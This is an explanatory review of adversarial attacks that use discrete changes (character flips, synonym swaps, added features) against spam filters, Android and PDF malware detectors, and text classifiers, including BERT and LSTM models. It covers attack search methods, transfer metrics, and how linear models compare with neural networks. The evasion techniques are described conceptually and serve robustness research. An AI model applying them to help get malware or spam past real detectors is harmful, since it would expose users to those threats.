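# Transfer of discrete adversarial perturbations between models, and whether linear models are as vulnerable as deep networks

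## Discrete perturbations and how their transfer is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, for example labelling an email as spam or legitimate, or an Android app as malicious or benign. Most classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples, and an attacker can often make one give a wrong answer by slightly altering the input. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way, within stated limits, so that a model misclassifies it even though its true label has not changed, as when an altered spam email is classified as legitimate but is still spam.

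A discrete perturbation changes an input in whole steps, such as replacing a word in a text or adding a permission to those an app requests. Much of the research on image classifiers studies perturbations that shift every pixel by an amount too small to notice, but text and programs cannot be changed so slightly. Attackers seldom have a copy of the detector they want to evade, so it matters whether perturbations found using one model also fool another, which is called transfer. Many detectors are linear models, which are far simpler than deep neural networks, and it is not obvious whether the simpler kind is easier to fool. The answers to both questions depend heavily on how one searches for perturbations and how one counts successes.

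*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a neural network that sorts news by topic, reading one character at a time. The network assigned a sentence about a township's birthday "in a mood of optimism" to World news with 57% confidence. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", it assigned the sentence to Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. Such typos had little effect on human readers, with the median accuracy of crowd workers on the same task falling from 87.49% to 85.71%. Replacing a whole word is more likely to change the true label, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, they could fool a word-level sentiment classifier with one or two swaps on 41 test sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

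The standard case for malware is Drebin, a detector for Android phones. It represents an app as a list of around a million yes-or-no features, such as permissions, system calls and network addresses. (DREBIN in capitals is the dataset of apps in this form, labelled benign or malicious.) *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes how an attacker can change this list without breaking the malware. Adding features is fairly safe, because an extra permission doesn't affect existing functions and a web address can be placed in a method that the app never calls. Removing features is harder, because the app may need them.

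Drebin's classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It has one weight per feature, adds the weights of the features present to a constant, and flags the app as malware if the total, f(x) = w·x + b, is zero or more. Naive Bayes and logistic regression decide in the same way but learn the weights differently. A deep network passes the input through several layers of nonlinear functions, so the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

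*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the target model as the one under attack and a white-box attack as one that uses full knowledge of the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, called the source model or surrogate, and then tries it on the target. Demontis and colleagues simulate both kinds of attack on Drebin. In their transfer setting, the attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm but has to train a surrogate on separately collected apps.

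### The fewest flips against a linear model

A white-box attacker can choose which features to flip in a linear model by sorting them. Adding a feature changes the score by that feature's weight, and removing it changes the score by the same amount in the other direction, regardless of any other flips. So if the attacker can make the flips independently, each one has a fixed gain, the amount by which it moves the score towards the wrong side. The attacker makes the available flips in descending order of gain until their total exceeds the margin, which is how far the score must move to reach the decision threshold.

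No other choice changes the prediction with fewer flips. The k largest gains have the greatest sum of any k gains, so if they aren't enough, no set of k flips is. The same procedure works for word swaps when the linear model uses only word counts. The attacker picks the replacement with the largest gain at each position, then sorts the positions by gain.

Here is a made-up case with two linear models and four possible flips.

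| Flip | Gain on the source (margin 2.0) | Gain on the target (margin 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A, B and C together | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| All four | 2.3 | 1.6 |

On the source model, flips A and B gain 1.6, which is too little to cross the threshold. Adding C brings the total to 2.1, which is enough, and no two flips would be. On the target model, the same three flips gain only 1.3 and the attack fails, mostly because B gains almost nothing there, compared with 0.7 on the source. A fourth flip, D, is unnecessary on the source because the score has already crossed the threshold, but on the target it raises the total to 1.6 and the attack succeeds.

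Going past the source's boundary therefore helps transfer. An example built from the fewest flips barely crosses the boundary, so a small difference between the two models' weights is enough to make it fail on the target. Demontis and colleagues instead formulate an attack that lowers the source's score as far as the permitted manipulations allow. The extra flips do not guarantee transfer, because D might have had a negative gain on the target. How often they help depends on how closely the two models' weights agree, which is a special case of gradient alignment.

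Experiments on malware usually avoid choosing between the two kinds of attack by plotting success against the number of changes. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), for example, modifies from 0 to 30 features in each of 1,000 DREBIN malware samples and plots the share that the detector classifies as legitimate at each budget. The starting point of such a curve matters because its value at zero changes is the share of malware that the detector missed before any attack.

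The sorting argument also implies that a linear model's vulnerability depends on how evenly its weights are spread. Demontis and colleagues show that the average drop in score over K changes cannot exceed the average of the K largest absolute weights. If the weights are scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, the worst-case drop per change with d features lies between 1/d, when all weights are equally large, and 1, when only one feature has a nonzero weight. Knowing that a model is linear therefore tells us very little about its vulnerability, since a few flips can defeat a model that relies on a few features, but a great many may be needed if the weights are spread out.

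All of this assumes that features can be flipped independently, which is not always true in real software. For example, encrypting the code around a suspicious system call to hide it can add other suspicious calls. When one flip forces others, their gains have to be counted together, and sorting individual flips by gain no longer guarantees the smallest perturbation.

### Searching for changes in a deep network

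In a deep network, the gain from one change depends on which other changes are made. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and the attacker may make two changes. Alone, change A gains 0.4, while B and C gain 0.1 each. A with either of the others gains 0.5, but B and C together gain 1.2. An attacker who picks changes by individual gain starts with A and fails, because only B and C together exceed the margin.

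To be certain of finding such a pair, one has to test combinations of substitutes, and there are too many to test. A text of W words with T possible substitutes for each has (T+1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*), which is about 3.7 quadrillion for twenty words and five substitutes. An efficient shortcut is also unlikely. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

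Attackers therefore use approximate searches. Greedy substitution tries each possible replacement on its own, keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and repeats from the altered text until the predicted label changes or the budget runs out. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best partial attempts at each step. In the toy case, greedy search picks A and gets stuck, whereas a beam of width two also keeps B or C and finds the winning pair on the next step.

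Even greedy search is slow because it runs the model once for every candidate. HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, replaces most of those runs with an estimate. The network receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. One backward pass gives the rate at which the loss (the training measure of error) changes with each entry in these lists. The estimated change in loss from replacing character a with character b at a given position is the rate for b minus the rate for a. One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to rank every possible flip in the text, whereas exact evaluation would need a forward pass for each letter of the alphabet at each position.

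For a linear model this ranking is exact, because the rates are the weights times a common factor. For a network it is a first-order estimate, which is accurate for tiny changes but less reliable for a change as large as swapping a character. HotFlip therefore recomputes the rates after each flip and adds a beam search of width 10. Changing at most 10% of the characters, it fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required 0.9 confidence in the wrong label. Greedy search did worse, particularly when high confidence was required, which is the neural-network equivalent of going past the boundary. The estimate is still used as a filter. In the attack on search systems that *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) revisits, the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then applies the one that helps most.

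Lei and colleagues use diminishing returns to explain when greedy search is good enough. Let f(S) be the best score for the attacker's chosen label when the attacker may alter only the features in the set S. f never falls as S grows, since the attacker can always leave a feature alone. It is submodular if adding a feature to a set never raises the score more than adding it to a subset would, that is, if f(X + c) − f(X) ≥ f(Y + c) − f(Y) whenever Y contains X. When f is submodular and never falls, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best gain possible within the budget. In a linear model, each feature adds the same amount whatever else is altered, so greedy search is exact. For the toy network, f is not submodular, because C adds 0.1 by itself but 1.1 after B.

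Lei and colleagues prove that two simplified kinds of text network satisfy the condition. The first is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's strongest response. The proof requires that the windows do not overlap, that the output weights are not negative, and that the attacker uses only replacements that raise every filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which reads word by word and carries a running state. Here the state must be a single number, the weights on it must be positive, and the activation function must be concave and never decreasing. The theorem does not cover the recurrent network they went on to attack, because that network has 512 hidden units.

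The guarantee applies to the score and not directly to the label. If the margin is 2.0 and the best set of changes would gain 3.0, greedy search is guaranteed to gain only 1.9, so it may fail on an input that an exact search would flip.

The choice of search method greatly affects how often an attack succeeds in practice. Lei and colleagues compared three methods on the same convolutional network for detecting fake news, with the same candidate words and at most 20% of words changed. A pure gradient method succeeded 12.8% of the time, plain greedy search 28.4%, and their own method, which uses the gradient to pick five words and then tries their replacements in combination, 45.4%. On spam the figures were 3.4%, 24.9% and 45.3%. Yoo and colleagues found the same effect for BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. On film reviews, with one fixed list of permitted substitutes, success ranged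 from 48.8% when the attack went through the words in random order to 82.4% for a search that evolves a population of altered texts, though the stronger search made about forty times as many queries. Changing the list of substitutes mattered even more, with the success rate of greedy search alone rising from 20.6% under their strictest rules to 78.6% under their loosest.

A network may therefore look more robust than a linear model only because the search against it was weaker. Recent work has not solved this problem. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, study a system that infers a small program from a few input-output examples, some of which an attacker corrupts. The pool of possible corruptions is small enough to search exhaustively. On tasks where an attack needs two corruptions, greedy search missed every attack that exhaustive search found, but a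 beam search of width 32 found them all. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, note that one successful paraphrase is enough to prove a text classifier vulnerable, but that failing to find one is little evidence of robustness unless the candidates cover the space of permitted paraphrases densely enough.

For a linear model with independent flips, sorting gives the true minimum number of changes needed, while any search on a network gives only an upper bound. So if a search finds three changes that fool a network, and a comparable linear model needs five, the network is the weaker of the two on that input, even if the search was crude. If the search finds nothing smaller than five changes for the network and the linear model needs three, the comparison is inconclusive, because a better search might find fewer. The same asymmetry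 affects comparisons of naive Bayes with neural networks under synonym swaps.

### Counting transfers

Transfer also depends on the search method used against the source model. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared a greedy attack with one in which a trained network proposes the changes. On film reviews, the greedy attack was stronger against the source model but less effective on other networks, while the trained attack kept roughly the same success rate. Transferability results therefore describe a particular combination of model and attack.

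The crudest measure of transfer is the target's accuracy on the perturbed inputs, where lower accuracy means more transfer. This measure does not separate errors that the perturbation caused from errors the target was already making, and it includes perturbations that never worked on the source. The transfer rate excludes perturbations that failed on the source. It is Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the source and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. Gu and colleagues call it the most popular measure.

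This rate still counts an attack as successful when the target had already misclassified the original input. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) therefore restricts the rate to inputs that both models classified correctly before the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) requires only that the target classified the original input correctly. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires that both models did, but not that the attack fooled the source.

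A last measure corrects for the fact that some models are easy to fool with adversarial examples computed on any model. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, train each target twice from different random starting points, compute adversarial examples on one copy and test them on the other. They use the resulting transfer rate as the target's base rate and compare it with the transfer rates from other models.

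The choice between these measures can reverse a ranking. Suppose 50 adversarial examples fool a source model that classified all 50 originals correctly, and we test them on two neural networks. The less accurate network misclassifies 10 of the originals and their perturbed versions, and the perturbations newly fool it on 12 of the other 40. The more accurate network classifies all 50 originals correctly but misclassifies 20 of the perturbed versions. Suppose also that examples from retrained copies fool the two networks at rates of 32% and 60%, respectively, counting only inputs that each network originally classified correctly.

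| Measure | Less accurate network | More accurate network | Which looks more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 50 examples | 56% | 60% | Less accurate |
| Transfer rate | 44% | 40% | Less accurate |
| Transfer rate, both models right at first | 30% | 40% | More accurate |
| Points below the retrained copy's rate | 2 | 20 | Less accurate |

The conclusion reverses when we discard the old mistakes, and reverses again when we allow for the base rate. Yuan and colleagues give a similar warning. If 70% of a source's examples fool one target and 50% fool another, transfer to the first seems better. But if the base rates are 90% and 60%, the first falls 20 points short of its base rate and the second only 10. The result can also depend on whether we subtract the base rate or divide by it. A rate of 70% is further below a base rate of 90% than 25% is below 40%, but it is a larger fraction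 of its base rate.

Counting only the examples that fooled the source can change which source looks better. Suppose two sources and the target all classify the same 100 inputs correctly. The attack fools the first source on 90 inputs, and 36 of those examples also fool the target. It fools the second source on 40, and 24 of those transfer. The second source has the higher conditional rate (60% against 40%), but the first yields more examples that fool both models (36 against 24). *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* prefers the conditional rate because this joint count also depends on the models' accuracy and on how well the attack worked on the source. The conditional rate is the right choice for testing whether two models share weaknesses, but an attacker would want the joint count. The conditional rate can also mislead when the search is weak, since a weak search probably succeeds mostly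 on inputs near the source's decision boundary, which may well be near the target's boundary too.

The base rate also suits linear models poorly. Training a regularised logistic regression or linear SVM to completion on fixed data gives essentially the same weights from any starting point, and naive Bayes has no random start. A "retrained copy" is therefore the same model, with a base rate near 100%, unless it is trained on different data. A more basic problem is that the base rate partly measures how easy the target is to fool. Subtracting it makes sense when measuring how much a difference in architecture reduces the attack's success, but much less sense when comparing the vulnerability of linear models and networks, because it removes part of the difference being measured.

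Gu and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no second copy. It divides the change a transferred perturbation causes in the target's output by the change a white-box perturbation causes in the same target's output. For discrete inputs, the result again depends on the quality of the search, because a poor white-box search makes the denominator too small and overstates the transfer.

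## Early attacks on spam and PDF filters

Attacks on linear spam filters came about ten years before the image experiments that made adversarial examples famous. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004. Spammers at that time misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate email. Deep networks attracted similar attention only from 2014.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter's designer and a spammer. The designer loses far more from blocking a legitimate email than from letting spam through. The spammer gains when a message gets through but incurs a penalty for each change, and so alters a message only if the smallest total penalty that gets it through is less than the gain. The spammer knows the filter's weights, which makes this a white-box attack. In the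 simplest version, the spammer can add up to 20 words, each with the same penalty, and the fewest-flips calculation gives the best strategy. Dalvi and colleagues tried this on a naive Bayes filter with 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 afterwards. A modified filter that anticipated the spammer's best move missed only 93, but this defence required knowing the spammer's penalties and strategy.

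When the game repeats, the spammer trains a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and uses this copy to compute the next attack, an early use of a surrogate. The filter's performance then alternates between two levels. Words that the spammer adds become common in spam and stop looking legitimate, so the spammer drops them, and they start to look legitimate again. The filter has already adapted by the time each new attack arrives, so this is not a clean test of transfer.

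### Adding good words to spam

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the weights. They attacked two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which is logistic regression when the features are yes-or-no. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately, as the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate email, so words more common in legitimate email have negative weights. Maximum entropy fits all the weights together to predict the labels, so a word's weight also depends on which other words tend to appear with it.

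The filters learned from 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and used just under 290,000 features. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate email. They attribute some of this high rate to users' labelling mistakes, and they found the filters more vulnerable at 5%. At the 10% setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

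To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Any set of added words whose weights sum to −1 will then get half of the blocked spam through. The average negative weight was similar in both filters (−0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maximum entropy), but the most negative weight was −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in maximum entropy. Maximum entropy, the more accurate filter, therefore had a few features that were far more useful to a spammer who could find them.

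A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words to add to a message. Lowd and Meek tested random dictionary words, the most frequent words in four collections of English, and words ranked by how much more frequent they were in those collections than in a public archive of spam. The last method left out words that never appeared in the spam archive. They also tested two methods that send trial messages to the filter to see which ones it blocks. The table shows how many added words each method needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

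| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | No number works | No number works |
| Most frequent English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Frequency ratio, Reuters news | 112 | 735 |
| Frequency ratio, written British English | 133 | 305 |
| Frequency ratio, spoken British English | 159 | 256 |
| Frequency ratio, Usenet messages | 257 | 149 |
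| First good words found with trial messages | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found with trial messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Adding frequent words helped spam evade the filter, but only in numbers that would swamp the original message. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) therefore described both methods as ineffective against naive Bayes.

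The frequency-ratio lists were much better, although the best figures, 112 and 149, come from different lists. A spammer who had to use one list against both filters would have done best with the spoken English list, which needed at most 256 words against either filter. The figures for guessed words are estimates based on the average weight of the words in each list, so some exceed the length of the list. For example, the Usenet ratio list had only 250 words, but the estimate for naive Bayes was 257.

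### Why the same words work on both filters

The ratio lists work because they approximate the filter's weights. The spammer can't see the legitimate email that the filter learned from, but news reports and conversations share much of its ordinary vocabulary, and spam is easy to collect. For example, a word that occurs in 2% of the legitimate messages and 0.5% of the spam in the filter's training data has a naive Bayes weight of ln(0.005/0.02), or about −1.4. If the same word occurs in 3% of news articles and 0.4% of the spammer's collected spam, the spammer's estimate is ln(0.004/0.03), or about −2.0. The estimate is too large in magnitude, but the spammer only needs the right sign and a rough ranking of the words.

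Maximum entropy calculates its weights differently but learns from the same messages, so words that are much more common in legitimate email still tend to get negative weights. It can rank those words differently, however, because when two words nearly always occur together, naive Bayes counts the evidence from each in full, while maximum entropy can divide it between them. This may be part of the reason the Reuters list was the best against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, though Lowd and Meek do not explain that result.

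One list gets spam past two filters, although the spammer never trains a classifier or tests the list on one. This is still transfer, but the transfer rate is undefined because there is no source model for the examples to fool first. The list works on both filters because both learned the same difference between spam and ordinary English.

Ranking words by frequency ratio amounts to building a crude naive Bayes model, with news articles standing in for legitimate email. This may explain why three of the four ratio lists needed fewer words against naive Bayes than against the other filter. The lists of frequent English words use no information about spam. Lowd and Meek estimate that these lists would also get spam past both filters, though far less efficiently.

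### Finding better words with trial messages

A spammer with an account behind the filter can find good words without knowing any weights. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and changes the accepted message towards the blocked one, a word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the threshold. The spammer can then test a dictionary word by adding it to the version that the filter only just blocks. If the word has a negative weight, the message will usually get through.

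To find the strongest words, the spammer adds a word typical of spam to the same message and tries the good words again. Only good words that outweigh the spam word get the message through, and repeating this with other spam words narrows the list. This takes about 62,000 trial messages for naive Bayes and 69,000 for maximum entropy, compared with roughly 3,000 and 4,000 for the simpler method. Lowd and Meek note that the extra messages might still be worthwhile for a spammer sending ten million emails.

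With trial messages, the maximum-entropy filter was easier to fool than naive Bayes, taking 9 words instead of 29. Without them, naive Bayes was somewhat easier to fool overall. Which of the two linear models is more vulnerable therefore depends on how well the attacker can locate the largest weights. Lowd and Meek also trained a maximum-entropy filter with stronger regularisation, which makes large weights less likely. Attacks on this filter needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

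Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, prove that an attacker can evade any linear filter with yes-or-no features just by sending trial messages. Their algorithm starts with the changes that would turn the attacker's spam into a message the filter accepts. It then repeatedly undoes one change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. The final message has at most twice the smallest possible number of changes, and the number of trials grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker does not have to recover the filter's weights, which would be hard because finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete.

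Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was frequent retraining. Adding up to 100 words from the simpler list of good words to each message cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on these altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the test used the same word lists before and after retraining, so it didn't measure how quickly a spammer could find new words that work on the retrained filter.

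### PDF malware that can only grow

A spammer can add, delete or misspell words, but some file formats make removing content difficult. A PDF file is a hierarchy of objects, with keywords that specify their types. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but the format allows anyone to append a new version with extra objects. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked malware detectors that count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs. The attacker can only raise these counts, adding at most 50 keywords in total.

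An attack that only adds features can evade a linear model only by adding those whose weights favour the legitimate class. A linear detector without such weights would be immune to additions, but it would ignore all evidence that a file is legitimate, which would probably make it less accurate.

The attack is easier when features are counts rather than yes-or-no values, because the attacker can keep adding the same keyword. The best strategy is to start with the keyword whose weight counts most towards classifying the file as legitimate, add it until its count reaches the detector's cap (100 in these experiments), and then move to the next. In most cases the first keyword was /Linearized. Spreading the weights over many features protects a linear model less when the features are counts, because repeating one such keyword may be enough to evade detection.

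Biggio and colleagues compared three kinds of model:

- a linear SVM;
- an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to training files, so that the effect of one keyword depends on the other counts;
- a neural network with one layer of hidden units between its input and output.

They collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and repeatedly split them into equal training and test sets. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured how much malware it missed as the attacker added keywords.

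An attacker with full knowledge computes the gradient of the target's score and adds the keyword that, according to the gradient, will lower the score most. The attack continues past the decision boundary, because a small change to the detector's threshold could catch a file that barely crosses it. An attacker with limited knowledge, as in the Drebin transfer setting, knows only the features and the type of model. This attacker trains a surrogate of the same type on 100 other files, using labels obtained from the target, and computes the attack on the surrogate. Training on the true labels gave similar results, since the targets classified almost all of these files correctly.

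Biggio and colleagues found that limited knowledge reduced the attack's success only slightly for all three models. This is less surprising than it sounds for the linear SVM, because the attack can transfer between two linear SVMs trained on similar files if the same one or two keywords strongly indicate a legitimate file in both, even if their other weights differ.

They also tried a version of the attack, called mimicry, that favours changes making the file resemble known legitimate files. The table compares it with the plain gradient attack. One result, for the RBF SVM with limited knowledge, comes from *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014).

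| Model | Gradient attack, full knowledge | Effect of mimicry, full knowledge | Effect of mimicry, limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Almost always succeeds with 5 to 10 additions | Less successful | Less successful |
| RBF SVM | Succeeds, but less easily than on the linear SVM | More successful | No significant improvement |
| Neural network | Stalls on most files | Much more successful | Much more successful |

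The neural network appeared by far the most robust of the three when tested with the plain gradient attack alone. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to flat regions in its output, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stops. The network converts an internal total h into a score between 0 and 1 using g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). If a change lowers h from 10 to 9, g falls by less than 0.0001, so the attack seems to make no progress even though the file is moving towards the boundary. An attacker with full knowledge could avoid this part of the problem by minimising h instead, since g always falls when h does. This might not be enough, because the hidden units can have flat regions too. Mimicry gives the search a direction to follow when the gradient is close to zero.

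### Whether nonlinear models were safer

Some researchers had concluded from weaker attacks that nonlinear models were inherently more robust. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of PDF malware by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, in which the most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files tested against an RBF SVM. Šrndić and Laskov suggested that the model's complex nonlinear transformation protected it. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear models and was too simple to test a nonlinear one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

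The experiments on spam and PDF files showed that accurate linear models can fail after a few additions, and that hiding the weights gives them little protection. They did not show that linear models are more vulnerable than deep networks. The RBF SVM resisted the same gradient attack better than the linear SVM, but this attack is exact for a linear model and can get stuck on a nonlinear one. The only neural network tested was very different from a deep network that reads whole sentences, since it had a single hidden layer and took about a hundred keyword counts as input.

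No one in these experiments computed an attack on a linear model and tried it on a neural network, or the reverse. Biggio and Roli describe the PDF study, which they co-wrote, as the first to show transfer of adversarial examples, "at least in a gray-box setting", by which they mean training the same algorithm on different data. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, recommends computing attacks on a surrogate with a smoother function than the target's. A linear SVM would have been an obvious surrogate for attacking the network, because the SVM's gradient never vanishes. But that gradient would have pointed to the same keywords for every file, and the PDF experiments don't show whether those keywords would also have lowered the network's score.

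## Synonym swaps against naive Bayes and three neural networks

The PDF experiments left open whether changes computed on a linear model would also fool a neural network. Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) tested this on text in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*. They replaced words with synonyms to fool naive Bayes and three neural networks, then tested the examples made for each model on the other three.

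The paper contradicts itself on whether linear models are easier to fool than neural networks. Kuleshov and colleagues write in the abstract and introduction that adversarial examples affect neural networks "as well as linear classifiers to a lesser degree", but in the discussion they write that the examples "affect linear models more". The machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper, according to a student's notes (Alshahrani, 2022). In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues later reworked the experiments and dropped both statements.

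### How the attack picks synonyms

The attack is a greedy search for word swaps that raise the wrong label's score. It can replace each word with any of the 15 nearest to it by word vector, a list of numbers chosen so that related words lie close together. The search stops once it has raised the wrong label's score to 0.7 or replaced half the words.

Ordinary word vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together, even opposites such as "good" and "bad". Kuleshov and colleagues therefore used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring known synonyms closer together. The resulting matches vary in quality. The nearest neighbours of "delicious" include "yummy" and "scrumptious", but those of "bad" include "inclement" and "naughty".

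Two constraints limit the swaps. First, the average of all the word vectors in the text must move by less than 0.2. The second constraint uses a trigram language model, which estimates the probability of a text from runs of three words. The natural logarithm of this probability may change by at most 2, so the altered text can be at most about seven times more or less probable than the original. Kuleshov and colleagues trained the language model on the same texts as the classifiers, so that an ungrammatical review could stay about as ungrammatical. They switched this constraint off for spam, which is often too garbled for the language model to be useful.

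The first constraint does little to prevent any single bad swap. In a review of 100 words, one swap moves the average by a hundredth of the distance between the old word and the new one, so the two words would have to be 20 units apart to break the limit. In practice, the constraint limits how many swaps can move the average in the same direction. The printed algorithm checks only the language-model constraint at each step, although the accompanying text describes both.

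For naive Bayes, this greedy search comes close to the exact method of sorting swaps by gain, but the swaps are not fully independent. The model records only whether a word occurs, so replacing one of two occurrences of "worst" does not remove "worst" from its input. The constraints also apply to the whole text, so one swap can rule out another. On the networks, the search can also miss effective combinations of swaps, which makes the networks look more robust than they are.

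TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks on text, includes a modified version of this attack. It uses GPT-2, a neural language model, in place of the trigram model, and it never changes very common words or changes the same word twice. It also counts an attack as successful once the correct label's score falls below 0.7, although in a two-class task a model that gives the correct label a score of 0.69 is still right. One of the attacks printed in the 2018 paper lowers the word-level convolutional network's score for a spam message from 98% to 68%. TextAttack would count that as a success, but under the paper's definition it is a failure. Success rates from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

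### Accuracy under attack in 2018

Kuleshov and colleagues used three tasks, each with two possible labels:

- telling spam from legitimate email, with about 75,000 messages from a public collection called TREC 2007;
- telling positive from negative Yelp reviews, mostly of restaurants, with 560,000 reviews for training;
- telling fake news from real news, with 6,336 articles.

Naive Bayes takes as input a list of which words occur in the text. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with 512 hidden units that averages its outputs over all positions. The word CNN is a convolutional network whose filters cover three words at a time. The LSTM and the word CNN both start from pretrained word vectors. The character CNN is a deeper convolutional network that takes letters as input instead of words.

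The table gives each model's accuracy in percent before and after the attack.

| Task | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word CNN | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, original | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.7 | not reported |
| Spam, attacked | 15.1 | 39.8 | 64.5 | not reported |
| Yelp, original | 87.9 | 95.3 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| Yelp, attacked | 9.0 | 24.0 | 39.0 | 53.0 |
| News, original | 91.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
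| News, attacked | 9.0 | 37.0 | 71.0 | 11.0 |

In the 2018 paper, the spam rows have three figures under four column headings. The 2021 version repeats them with a dash under the character CNN, so the figures are for the other three models.

Naive Bayes had the lowest accuracy under attack on every task, so these results support the discussion's statement and contradict the abstract's. Its lower starting accuracy on Yelp does not explain this, because it also lost the most there: 79 percentage points, compared with 71 for the LSTM, 56 for the word CNN and 42 for the character CNN. The abstract's figure, that up to 90% of inputs can be altered to fool a classifier, seems to come from naive Bayes. The attack turned about 90% of naive Bayes's correct predictions on Yelp and news into errors, while the highest share for any neural network was 88%, for the character CNN on news.

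Kuleshov and colleagues suggest that text classifiers are fairly shallow and that words carry more meaning than pixels, which leaves less for the later layers of a network to compute. This could explain why linear models and networks differ less on text than on images, but not why the linear model did worse. Depth doesn't explain how the networks rank in robustness either, since the character CNN is the deepest and was the most robust on Yelp but the least robust on news.

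As a control, Kuleshov and colleagues chose randomly among the permitted swaps instead of picking the most damaging one. Random swaps lowered accuracy by less than three points in every case except naive Bayes on news, where it fell from 91% to 84%. Almost all of the attack's damage therefore came from choosing the swaps to fool the model.

### The revised results of 2021

In 2021, Kuleshov and colleagues changed the attack's settings. It now considered 20 neighbours for each word, but only those with the same part of speech, and continued until the wrong label's score reached 0.9. It replaced about 10% of the words on average, whereas in 2018 it typically replaced 10% to 30%. Here is the accuracy under attack, in percent, for both versions.

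| Task and version | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word CNN | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 2018 | 9.0 | 24.0 | 39.0 | 53.0 |
| Yelp, 2021 | 44.5 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 49.8 |
| News, 2018 | 9.0 | 37.0 | 71.0 | 11.0 |
| News, 2021 | 51.0 | 30.0 | 79.6 | 11.0 |

On Yelp, naive Bayes went from losing the most accuracy to losing the least, at 43.5 points compared with 45 to 62 for the networks. On news, only the word CNN now did better. Naive Bayes remained the weakest model on spam, but the spam figures are identical to those from 2018, so Kuleshov and colleagues probably did not run the revised attack on that task.

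The paper does not explain the change. The part-of-speech rule may have helped naive Bayes by forbidding swaps such as "stores" to "storing", which the earlier attack had used against it. But the rule applied to every model, and the LSTM and word CNN each became easier to fool on one of the two tasks.

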